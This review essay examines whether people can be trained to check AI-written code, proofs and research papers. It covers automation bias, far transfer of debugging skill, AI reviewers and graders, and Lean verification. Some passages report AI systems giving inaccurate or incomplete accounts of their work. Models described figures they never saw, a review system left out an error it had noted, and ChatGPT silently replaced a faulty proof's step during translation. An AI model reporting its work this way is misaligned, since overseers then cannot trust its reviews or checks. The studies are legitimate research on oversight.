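In the second test, people answered multiple-choice questions from various academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The lessons made no difference. People who took them got 74.4% of the answers right, compared with 75.0% for those who didn't. People who saw the advice beside each question, without the lessons, scored lower, at 69.8%, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

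Mozannar and colleagues think the lessons had little to add because the model explained each answer in a sentence, and these explanations often expressed uncertainty. People answering alone were also right only 52.8% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the model. The comparison group had some teaching too, since everyone had read a card giving the AI's accuracy overall and on particular kinds of case.

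### Predicting a failure

To explain the negative result, Stringham and colleagues first checked whether GPT-3.5-turbo's errors formed groups worth teaching, and found that they did. In two of the health subjects, the model got at least one question in three wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). Together, these subjects accounted for 36.7% of the errors on the health questions.

The descriptions were weaker. Stringham and colleagues had a language model rate how well automatic descriptions matched the known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). On the mathematics questions, the method of Mozannar and colleagues scored 2.4, while giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored 4.5. Stringham and colleagues say that descriptions scoring 2 are too far from the truth to be useful and that those scoring 3 often leave out something important.

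They also objected to the final measure. Someone may correctly predict that the model will get a question about anatomy wrong, but know too little anatomy to do better. Their score then stays the same even though the lesson worked. So in their own study they asked participants only whether they would use the AI for each question. Twenty people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, judged 20 questions, studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations, p = 0.0009).

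Average accuracy at anticipating failures rose in some subjects, such as global facts (from 13% to 87%), and fell in others, such as moral scenarios (from 64% to 12%). Most of the subjects where people improved appeared by name in the lessons. Where people got worse, they seem to have applied a description from the lessons to questions it didn't fit. An auditor who learns that a model misuses theorems about limits could similarly distrust every limit in a proof, even the sound ones.

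The descriptions may not account for all of the gain. The study had no comparison group, and people saw the same questions twice. They also improved from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the descriptions. Knowing the patterns can't explain that, so the lessons probably also changed how willing people were to use the AI in general. But Stringham and colleagues took the descriptions from the 2023 study and consider them poor, so better ones might have helped more.

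Predicting where a model fails helps an auditor decide where to spend time, but the auditor still has to find the error. None of these participants had to locate a faulty step, so the research on failure patterns supports teaching people what to check first but provides little evidence about whether they would then check it well.

### Warnings without details

Most AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI advice for tasks and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students who saw the standard ChatGPT notice took its diagnostic advice about as often as students who didn't see it. In another, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce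 the influence of specific false claims.

Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Blanchard and colleagues call the evidence limited, but they cite research by Cabrera and others in which such descriptions improved people's reliance on AI across three kinds of task. Naming a kind of error may have given people something to search for, as in the code review experiment on security flaws.

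People with more training in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional help from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, these doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free advice.

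The trial can't support the newsletter's conclusion that education isn't the problem, because every doctor in it had the training and there was no untrained group for comparison. The other group also received correct advice on all six cases, so part of the gap between the groups may come from that help rather than from harm done by the errors.

### How people who miss planted errors behave

If warnings are too vague, a course could instead teach people to behave like those who catch errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people as they used a language model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible false information in the model's answers, and they compared people whose final work contained it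 with people who had corrected it.

People who relied less on the model tended to read the task carefully before consulting the model. They edited what they pasted and worked more independently once they had verified an answer. Those who relied on it heavily often skipped the careful reading, copied whole sections and kept returning to the model's answers. Some of them hesitated over a false claim and asked the model a follow-up question about it, but then accepted the claim.

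That last pattern matters because it probably feels like checking to the person doing it. Asking a system whether it made an error is no substitute for consulting a source, doing a calculation or running a test. Blanchard and colleagues found that citations, which make outside checking easier, were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

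Liu and colleagues' results are correlations, so they can't show that copying someone else's habits would help. People who already understood a task may have had both the confidence to edit the model's text and the knowledge to correct it. The participants also had a time limit and were given tasks meant to require the model's help, which would encourage anyone to paste its text.

People may have trouble correcting these habits by themselves, because they can't easily tell when an AI has misled them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students, of whom 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI's influence on them higher than the other students did, so they apparently noticed that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better.

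### Practice with the answers revealed

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience teaches people how far to trust a model. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Depending on the group, the model was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. A second experiment left out this feedback.

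| | Persuaded by a model that had always been right | Persuaded by a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

People learned to discount a bad adviser after a handful of conversations, but only if they received feedback. Reliance usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so they mainly learned distrust.

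Feedback taught people how much to trust the model, which is a change of criterion, but it did not teach them to recognise a false argument. In the first experiment, a model with a perfect record moved people's confidence about 45 points towards its answer on the fifth and final question overall, and about 46 points when that answer was false. The questions were hard (students in a preliminary test got 47% right when choosing between two answers), so many people may not have known enough to judge the arguments.

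Training auditors on a strong model's ordinary output may make them too trusting. If 95 of every 100 proofs are correct, honest feedback will mostly teach auditors to trust the model, and they will be more likely to accept the other five.

### When the model changes

A list of failures describes one model, and may be out of date by the time people have learned it. Stringham and colleagues also examined 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each required. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 in five groups, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The more capable GPT-4o had one such group, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. People who had learned the first five groups and then switched to GPT-4o would be on guard against at least four that no longer met the threshold. Even if they learned GPT-4o's one group instead, they would have no warning of the other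 89% of its errors.

Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are old by the standards of late 2026. The errors might also form larger groups if researchers sorted them by the kind of mistake instead of the topic. Referees saw a tendency to gloss over the hardest step in machine-written proofs on quite different subjects, which a list of topics would not show. But if a better model's errors are more scattered, there will be less to teach about it and less time to teach it.

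Supporters of training may argue that a habit of checking will outlast any list of known errors. The life-support experiments offer some evidence for this, because students who had met one failure kept checking after their trust had recovered. But they were still using the same aid two hours later, so the experiments don't show whether the habit would survive a switch to a better one. The students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment also became more careful only about the function that had failed. A programmer who has caught a model inventing functions might therefore keep looking up every function but still not check whether the code works on unusual inputs.

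Some habits depend less on the model, such as reading the task before the answer and checking a claim against something other than the system that made it. These habits are reasonable to teach, but the evidence for them comes from observing people who already had them.

The alternative is to make a new list for each model. Stringham and colleagues consider automation essential for this because models keep changing. Software can quickly group and describe errors once someone has established which answers are wrong. An answer key is enough to establish this for school mathematics, but research proofs require experts such as First Proof's referees. The leading systems had already improved by First Proof's next batch, four months later.

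## Does practice on one kind of work carry over to another?

If practice at checking code also made people better at checking proofs and papers, one course could be enough for all three. Psychologists have looked for this kind of carryover between different tasks, called far transfer, for more than a century. They have found it mainly where people learned a specific procedure or rule and then faced a different task that required it.

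### What code, proofs and papers have in common

Schools once taught Latin and geometry partly in the belief that they trained the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this belief in 1901. In one experiment, people got better at estimating the areas of rectangles with practice, but improved much less at judging other shapes and sizes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only as far as the two share elements, such as facts or steps.

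Auditing code, proofs and papers involves at least three shared elements. The reader can trace what each part depends on, try extreme cases, and compare the work's claims with the support for them. The table gives an invented fault for each.

| Check | Code | Proof | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace what a step depends on | A search works only on a sorted list, but nothing sorts the list | A step uses a theorem about continuous functions, but nothing shows that the function is continuous | A statistical test assumes independent measurements, but the researchers measured each patient five times |
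| Try an extreme case | A function that averages a list divides by zero if the list is empty | A step divides both sides by x, which could be 0 | A formula predicts a negative number of hospital admissions in the smallest towns |
| Compare the claim with its support | The description promises correct results for any date, but the code gives every year 365 days | The theorem is about all whole numbers, but the argument covers only positive ones | The trial enrolled only men under 40, but the abstract recommends the drug for all adults |

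Other parts of the work differ. A programmer can run code, but no one can run a proof without first translating it into a formal language. One counterexample refutes a theorem, but one patient who got worse doesn't refute the claim that a drug helps on average. The reader of a paper has to think about chance and biased samples, which rarely matter in a proof. Spotting each fault in the table also takes some knowledge of its subject. A mathematician who has never learned how the search works won't know that the list has to be sorted.

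Researchers have also disagreed about how different two tasks must be before transfer between them counts as "far". Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed in 2002 describing the distance along several dimensions. Some concern the setting: the field of knowledge, the place, the time since training, the purpose (such as study or paid work), whether people work alone, and the format of the task. Others concern the skill itself, including whether it is a specific procedure or a general principle, and whether people must realise without a prompt that it applies. For example, a programmer might learn in a March course to check whether code handles empty lists, then referee a machine-written proof in September that divides by x. The field, purpose and time have changed, and the programmer must realise without a prompt that the same lesson applies to checking whether x can be zero.

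The hardest part of applying a skill to a new kind of work can be noticing that it applies. Pea and Kurland observe in *On the Cognitive Effects of Learning Computer Programming* that even adults have trouble recognising that two problems share a logical structure when their subjects differ. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads, then tried to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Without a hint, only about three in ten thought of using several weak rays from different directions, but about three quarters did once the researchers hinted that the story might help.

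### Teaching children to debug

The experiment that comes closest to a transfer of auditing skill used LOGO, a programming language in which children type commands to move a "turtle" that draws on the screen. LOGO's best-known advocate, Seymour Papert, argued that children who explored it freely would develop general thinking skills. David Klahr and Sharon Carver were less optimistic, because children in two LOGO courses they had studied had not discovered how to debug effectively. So they worked out the steps a good debugger takes and taught them directly, in a study published in 1988.

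A child first ran the program and compared the drawing with the intended one. If the two differed, the child went through four stages:

1. **Identify the bug.** Describe the difference and work out what kind of mistake could cause it. If the roof of a house points sideways, for example, the program probably turns the turtle by the wrong angle.
2. **Represent the program.** Recall how the program is divided up, and which part draws the roof.
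3. **Locate the bug.** Go to that part and look for a faulty turn.
4. **Correct it.** Change the command, then run the program again.

The procedure uses the kind of mistake and the structure of the program to narrow the search, so the child does not have to read every line.

The sample was small, and the children were in grades 3 to 6, mostly aged 8 to 12. According to a table in De Corte, Verschaffel and Schrooten (1992), in *Kognitive Effekte computergestützten Lernens*, they spent about 50 hours on LOGO. Some began with graphics and others with programs that process lists of words. To test transfer, Klahr and Carver gave the children written directions for everyday jobs, such as arranging objects or following a route, each containing a mistake. After the course, the children corrected these directions more accurately. They also searched more selectively, going to the part likely to be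 wrong instead of reading from the top.

This is far transfer in the sense that matters for auditing, because a list of travel directions looks nothing like LOGO. But the test was close to the training on most of Barnett and Ceci's other dimensions. The children took it at school, for the same teachers or researchers, and in a similar format.

More importantly, they knew that the directions were faulty and could compare the intended result with the one the directions produced. The four stages begin with that comparison. A person who reads a machine-written proof of a true theorem has no wrong result to start from. The study is therefore good evidence that people can transfer a method for tracing a known failure to its cause, but it didn't test whether they can transfer the ability to tell whether anything is wrong.

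### LOGO without the lessons

*Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills* (Pea and Kurland, 1984) describes two experiments that are often taken as evidence against transfer. Both took place at a Manhattan private school where children learned Logo mostly by working on their own projects.

In an experiment by Pea and Kurland, 32 children planned the shortest route for doing six classroom chores, such as watering plants and washing tables. Half had been learning LOGO, in classes that averaged about 30 hours of programming by the end of the year. Each plan was scored so that the shortest route earned about 100 points. At the start, the LOGO children's final plans averaged 83 points and the other children's 64. Four months later, the averages were 97 and 84. The groups didn't differ significantly at either time, and the LOGO children's lead had shrunk, so there is no sign that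 programming helped. They probably led from the beginning because of how the researchers chose them, partly for having already spent a lot of time on LOGO.

The following year, Pea and Kurland made the task more like programming. Children instructed a simulated robot to do the chores, and the computer rejected impossible commands and reported how long each plan would take. After a year of LOGO, 32 children's third plans took the robot an average of 1,162 seconds, compared with 1,135 seconds for 32 children who hadn't learned LOGO. The best possible time was 900 seconds, so both groups had plenty of room to improve.

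Two of the predictions in this second experiment were about debugging. Pea and Kurland expected the programmers to check their plans more often and to refine an earlier plan instead of starting again. Neither happened. Children in both groups hardly ever asked to see their plan or the list of remaining chores, although an on-screen message told them they could. With 32 children per group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of half a standard deviation, but the results show no sign of one.

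These results are compatible with Klahr and Carver's. The Manhattan teachers didn't teach a procedure for debugging or planning, and Pea and Kurland limited their conclusion to this kind of discovery learning. They thought it very plausible that programming could discipline thinking if teachers taught thinking skills explicitly, and noted that nobody had yet tried the experiment. Pea told Education Week that teachers should explain how to apply LOGO's principles elsewhere and rely less on discovery (Euchner, 1983, *Debate Grows on LOGO’s Effect on Thinking Skills*).

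The children had also learned little programming that they could have transferred. In related research that Euchner describes, 50 children averaged 34 out of 100 on a programming test after 25 to 29 hours of LOGO, and only three scored above 75. Few of the best programmers could explain commands they had used in their own programs. Kurland et al. (1986) also found that many high school students still had only a basic understanding of programming after two years of it, and that their experience didn't help them in other areas with a similar formal structure.

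Finally, one research team tested planning a route, while Klahr and Carver tested finding a mistake in somebody else's directions. Klahr and Carver's test called for the same steps they had taught, which Thorndike and Woodworth's theory requires for practice to carry over.

### Is it the teaching or the programming?

De Corte and colleagues review several later LOGO studies that combined explicit teaching with more practice, and most of them found some transfer. In their own experiment, two classes of 24 sixth-graders spent about 60 hours over a year learning to plan and debug LOGO programs, while a third class learned no LOGO. Both LOGO classes did better on tests of finding and fixing errors, dividing up problems and drawing diagrams, mainly where the test resembled their LOGO work, but they did no better at planning. One of them also had lessons on applying the methods to arithmetic problems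 but gained nothing extra, apparently because the children hadn't mastered applying them.

Comparing whole classes is risky because one class may have had a better teacher. Douglas Clements avoided this problem by randomly assigning 48 eight-year-olds to use LOGO or other software. The LOGO children learned about four cartoon characters who stood for parts of problem solving, including a "Debugger". Afterwards, they needed fewer hints than the other group to monitor their own solutions to new problems. But they had also spent nearly 58 hours with their teachers, while the other group had spent about 19, and the extra attention may explain some of the difference.

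The most informative comparison is by Karen Swan, who randomly assigned 100 children with previous LOGO experience to three groups, which each worked for 15 hours. The first group learned explicit problem-solving strategies and practised them in LOGO. The second had the same lessons but practised by cutting and pasting paper shapes, and the third worked on LOGO projects without the lessons. On problems from other settings, the group with both lessons and LOGO practice generally improved most. The paper group did no better than the group without lessons.

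So explicit teaching alone wasn't enough. A likely reason is that a child using LOGO sees at once whether a solution works, whereas a child with scissors can believe a wrong answer is right. If so, code may be better to practise on than proofs or papers, even for people who will later check something else. For example, an instructor can run a function on an empty list to prove to a doubting student that it fails. Swan's study didn't test this explanation, and the children in it were solving problems, not looking for other people's mistakes.

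Research on programming continues to support teaching debugging explicitly. Spoerer and Michaeli (2025) note that a 2008 review of debugging research supported it, and the meta-analysis *Debugging in Computational Thinking* (2024) found systematic instruction particularly effective. *PRIMMDebug* (2025) explains that teachers demonstrate the steps and encourage students to adopt them. Students don't always do so. When Amy Ko and colleagues taught written debugging strategies to 17 teenagers at a summer programming camp, the teenagers said the strategies were valuable, but many went back to trial and error. People who stop using a procedure while still working on code are unlikely to use it on a proof.

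### Rules that apply to many subjects

Research on statistical reasoning is more encouraging. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large sample is usually a better guide than a small one. They then asked about everyday situations, such as why a restaurant that served an excellent first meal might disappoint on the next visit. Untrained people gave a statistical explanation roughly four times in ten. After a short lesson with the rule and worked examples, people did so more than six times in ten, and the lesson helped with problems on many topics.

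In a later experiment, Fong and Nisbett taught the rule with examples from either sport or ability testing. Right after the lesson, people used it equally well in both areas. Two weeks later, they used it less in the area their examples hadn't covered, but still more than people who had no lesson. A test on the day of a course can therefore overstate how widely people will apply a skill at work.

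Longer education can have larger effects. Darrin Lehman, Richard Lempert and Nisbett (1988) tested the reasoning of University of Michigan graduate students in four subjects, at the start of their training and two years later. The questions on statistics and research methods covered scientific and everyday claims, and students had to judge, for example, whether a comparison lacked a control group. Psychology students' scores on these questions rose by about 70% and medical students' by about 25%, while law and chemistry students didn't improve. Psychology, medical and law students also improved on problems about conditional statements ("if p, then q"), but chemistry students didn't.

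The chemists were presumably as intelligent and hard-working as the others, but their training seldom required them to reason about uncertain evidence from people, so they didn't get better at it. The theory of shared elements predicts this if an element can be as abstract as "ask what would have happened without the treatment". But the psychologists needed two years of study in a subject that uses such questions constantly. Students were also not randomly assigned to subjects, so psychology may attract people who learn these rules more readily.

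For auditing, the result is most relevant to papers. A person who learns to ask about control groups and sample sizes can use both questions on a medical trial, a psychology experiment or a test of a new teaching method. That would be useful, but it's still transfer from one paper to another, and a question about control groups doesn't apply to a proof.

### Reasons for doubt

Far transfer looks much less promising in research on activities that people take up hoping to become cleverer. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training, and found that people got better at what they had practised, but that gains in general ability or schoolwork were smaller in better-designed experiments. When the comparison group also did something new and interesting, the benefit was close to zero. Much of the apparent transfer in the weaker studies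 probably came from the novelty of the lessons and people's expectations of them.

Programming practice carries over somewhat better. Ronny Scherer and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 105 studies found that learning to program improved skills outside programming by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. But the effects were again larger in studies whose comparison group did nothing special, and larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, so 0.47 is probably too high.

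These findings are strong evidence against the idea that checking code makes people more vigilant in general, but weaker evidence against the transfer of a particular procedure. A chess player has no obvious use for chess skills on an arithmetic test, whereas a programmer who has practised trying extreme cases can also try them on a formula in a proof.

Medicine offers a closer comparison, because a doctor making a diagnosis has to work out what is wrong from incomplete signs. In the 1970s, Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched doctors work through simulated cases. Good and poor diagnosticians used much the same method, forming a few hypotheses early and testing them. A doctor's performance on one case only weakly predicted their performance on the next, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3. Researchers call this case-specificity, and usually explain it by the need to know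 about the particular disease.

If auditing is similar, someone who finds the error in a proof about primes may be little better than average on a proof about limits, let alone on a program. But part of the low correlation could be noise, because a score on a single case is unreliable. Likewise, if auditors are tested on one proof and one program, a weak correlation between the two scores might mean that the skills are separate, or only that each test was too short.

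*An empirical analysis of team review approaches for teaching quality software development* (2010) describes undergraduates in Pakistan who reviewed one another's work in a one-semester course. Teams from a domain similar to the author's found defects more effectively than teams from a different domain. All the students were taking the same course, so knowledge of the subject probably mattered more than knowledge of how to review. Teams from a different domain did better when the author was absent, perhaps because an author who explains the work leads reviewers to see it the same way.

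Experienced programmers keep some of their advantage when they work in an unfamiliar language. In a 1986 experiment, Leo Gugerty and Gary Olson gave beginners and graduate students a faulty program in LOGO, which neither group had used before. The graduate students were faster and introduced fewer new bugs, mainly because they better understood what the program was meant to do. LOGO has a lot in common with Pascal, which they already knew, including loops and procedures, but a proof has much less in common with either language.

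### What should transfer

The habits in the table above are the best candidates to carry over, because each is a specific question a reader can ask of any technical work: what does this depend on, does it hold in the extreme case, and does the support cover the whole claim? Klahr and Carver's study suggests that even children can learn a procedure of this kind on programs and apply it to plain English.

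Outsiders can ask these questions, but they usually need knowledge of the field to answer them, as with proofs, and to judge which gaps matter. A mathematician lets a colleague omit a routine calculation, and a programmer ignores a missing check for a value that can't occur, but neither can easily tell which omissions are harmless in the other's work. Someone who asks these questions in a new field will therefore probably raise more false alarms than in their own.

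Familiarity with common faults should transfer least. It lets an experienced reviewer search code selectively, as Klahr and Carver taught children to do, but it comes from programming examples.

Some kinds of work are also more alike than others. Code and proofs are probably closest for logical errors, since a missing case in a program is nearly the same mistake as a missing case in a proof. Papers that report experiments resemble one another more than they resemble code or proofs, because their worst faults are often in how the researchers collected the data. A machine-learning paper that contains a theorem, a program and an experiment would need all three kinds of checking, and a reader might be good at only one.

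### An experiment between code, proofs and papers

There seems to be no published experiment in which people practised finding errors in one of the three kinds of work (code, proofs or papers) and were then tested on the other two. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. The participants would need to be able to read all three, as doctoral students in statistics usually can. Researchers would randomly assign them to five groups. Three groups would spend the same number of hours finding planted errors, one in code, one in proofs and one in papers, with prompt feedback. A fourth would spend those hours writing programs and proofs and analysing data, to get as much contact with the material without practising checking. The fifth would only be warned that machine-written work contains mistakes.

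Everyone would take a test on all three kinds of work before the training, again straight afterwards, and again three months later, with new items each time. At least half of the items would be sound, and readers would earn credit for an error only if they located it. The planted errors would come in two sorts:

- **Matched errors** would have the same structure in all three kinds of work, as in the table. Researchers would adjust them in advance until untrained readers found about half of them in each.
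- **Local errors** would belong to one kind of work, such as a program that never closes its files or a trial in which the doctors knew who had received the drug.

If people transfer shared procedures, those who trained on code should find more of the matched errors in proofs and papers, but no more of the local ones. If the course only made them suspicious, they should perform like the group that heard the warning, finding more errors and raising more false alarms on everything. If they gained only knowledge about code, they should improve only on code. After the last test, the researchers would ask readers about the facts behind each error they missed, to find out whether they lacked the knowledge or didn't use it.

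The experiment could also include a reminder, an idea borrowed from Gick and Holyoak. Before the final test, half of each group would read one sentence telling them to use the checks they had practised. If this made a large difference, the training would have taught people a skill they could use on other work but didn't think to use. An employer could then fix most of the problem by printing three questions at the top of every review form.

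The main obstacle to the trial is the number of people it would need. The self-explanation booklet for proofs had an effect of 0.35 standard deviations on a new proof after 20 days, and an effect on a different kind of work would probably be smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 175 people in each. If scores before and after the training correlated at 0.6, adjusting for the earlier scores would reduce this to about 112 per group, or 560 across the five groups. Few universities have that many doctoral students in statistics, so several would have to take part. A first trial could include only the group that practised on code and the group that wrote programs and proofs, which would require about 224 people.

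## Is human checking still worth training when AI systems can check?

At the *BMJ*, a day of training helped reviewers find about one more planted error out of nine. Changing an AI reviewer's instructions can help it far more. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a one-sentence prompt with detailed instructions raised the share of planted errors that an AI agent found in astrophysics papers from 29% to 61%. Anyone can give those instructions to a thousand copies of the agent, none of which will need refresher training six months later.

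A serious objection to training people is that even an imperfect AI checker is a better investment if it finds more errors than a trained person for the same money, and each new model may widen its lead. For proofs, a formal checker can verify every step. Because of automation bias, a person who reads the work after an AI checker may approve whatever it approved and add only delay. On this view, an organisation should spend its training budget on a second AI system to check the first.

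### AI reviewers and planted errors in papers

Zubeldia and colleagues used language models to plant 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were in the papers' mathematics, numbers, citations and general argument. A subtle error might be a number in the abstract that differs from the main text in the second decimal place, and a blatant one might be a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100.

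The three strongest of the twelve AI reviewers found 57 to 73% of the subtle errors. Two small open-weight models built for checking papers found less than 5% of the errors, even among the blatant ones. One of these was trained on about 79,000 conference reviews and apparently learned to imitate their style without learning to find mistakes.

The table shows the share of all planted errors that four of the systems found in the astrophysics papers.

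| AI reviewer | One-sentence prompt | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8% | 61.0% |

Claude Code can run programs and open other papers. With the short prompt, it only read each paper and replied. With the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' claims, but it never opened a cited paper and found only 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built to open the cited papers every time, found 47%. An AI reviewer can therefore fail to use the tools it has for finding errors, much like the programmers who overlooked security flaws until researchers told them to look.

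Each system also reviewed the papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were wrong much more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the leading systems. These are shares of the objections raised, not false-alarm rates, so they can't be used to calculate d′. AI models did most of the scoring, and a person checked their decisions about planted errors for only one paper.

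In *To Err Is Human*, an earlier test by Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), a checker built on GPT-5 found a similar share, 60%, of the 90 errors they had planted in copies of five of their own papers. They also examined 316 objections that the checker had raised to 60 published AI papers. They confirmed 263, and the other 53 (17%) were wrong.

Less capable systems find far fewer errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older open-weight models on 145 planted errors. The models found 12% of them, or 22% when prompted to cross-check the paper's claims. When the models had no access to a paper's figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway.

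*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested AI review systems on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. Their own system found 27% of the errors, and the next best found 21%. Their system sometimes recorded the error in its notes but left it out of the review. These systems ran on weaker models than the leaders in the first test, which could explain the low figures, but logical errors may also be harder to find than wrong numbers.

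These results can't be fairly compared with those of the *BMJ*'s reviewers, who found between a quarter and a third of the major errors, because none of the tests gave people and AI systems the same papers, instructions and scoring. The *BMJ*'s errors included flaws in how researchers had run a trial, such as biased randomisation, while Zubeldia and colleagues left out problems like missing controls and inadequate experiments because they are harder to score. A program can compare every number in an abstract with every table in a paper, which few volunteers would attempt. The *BMJ*'s reviewers could also stop once they had enough reasons to reject a paper.

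### AI graders of proofs

Proof grading allows a slightly closer comparison, because experts and AI models have marked the same work. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. This gave them 48 solutions, which experts graded from 0 to 7. The researchers measured agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones.

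Agreement between two experts was 0.76. Standard AI grading stayed below 0.70, even when the models had a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without those aids, the best model reached only 0.53, which is the more relevant result for research because nobody has a correct solution to compare a new proof against. Some models also graded too generously, two of them by about two points on average. Stronger systems were available by late 2026, so these figures probably understate what AI graders can now do.

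A test on research-level proofs was more favourable to AI but very small. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) used 21 proofs from the First Proof project, ten of them invalid. A model that judged each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed contained fluent errors, in this case false claims about unfamiliar mathematics presented in a rigorous-looking form.

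Sun then had the model write out the justification for each step. The model caught all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three of the eleven valid ones. In one of those three, specialists assume by convention that the groups in question have a certain property, but the model did not. A mathematician from another field might have raised the same objection.

A checker that finds more errors can still be worse if it also rejects more correct work. In Tanveer (2026), *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, a model answered 100 olympiad problems and got 52 right. When it reviewed its own answers, it rejected 85% of the wrong ones but also 35% of the right ones. A model from another company rejected only 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. Its d′, a measure of how well a reviewer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, was about 2.23, compared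 with 1.45 for self-review.

The first model then revised its rejected answers. It ended with 58 right answers after reviewing itself and 64 after the other model's review, but the difference was not statistically significant. The problems all had numerical answers, so this did not test proof grading. Also, 16% of the other model's reviews were unusable and counted as acceptances, which lowered both of its rejection rates.

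Someone has to decide which of an AI checker's objections are right. This is a narrower task than searching a whole paper for errors, but it takes much of the same knowledge. A second AI system could judge the objections, but it would also make mistakes.

### What a formal proof checker leaves to people

Formal checking in Lean avoids this problem for the steps of a proof, and it can find errors that generations of experts have missed. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents' version took 24 days.

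The work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, mistakes in tables or omitted conditions, but 34 were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important part of the classification. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, found an issue in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, describes the proof as wrong but the theorem as true.

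This strongly supports the objection when it comes to the steps of a proof. Specialists had relied on these papers for decades, and it would be unreasonable to expect a short course to make other readers more thorough than those specialists. The specialists were still right about the classification itself.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This statement is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

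Lean would reject any proof of that version, which would alert its author. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone fixed the problem with zero by requiring a, b and c to be odd. The theorem would then be trivial, because the sum of two odd numbers is even and can't equal an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and a hurried reader might think it had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

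The same problem can hide in definitions. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of 26 exceptional groups. According to Xena, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be missing a group, making the theorem false. But a proof would not reveal a definition that was too loose and covered extra groups, because the theorem would become easier to prove and Lean would still accept the proof.

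A formal proof may also concern a different result from the one in the paper's title. Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October 2026 release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main theorem.

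A Lean proof can differ from the written proof even when the theorem is the same. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT was supposed to translate the argument into Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted a sound proof of a true theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

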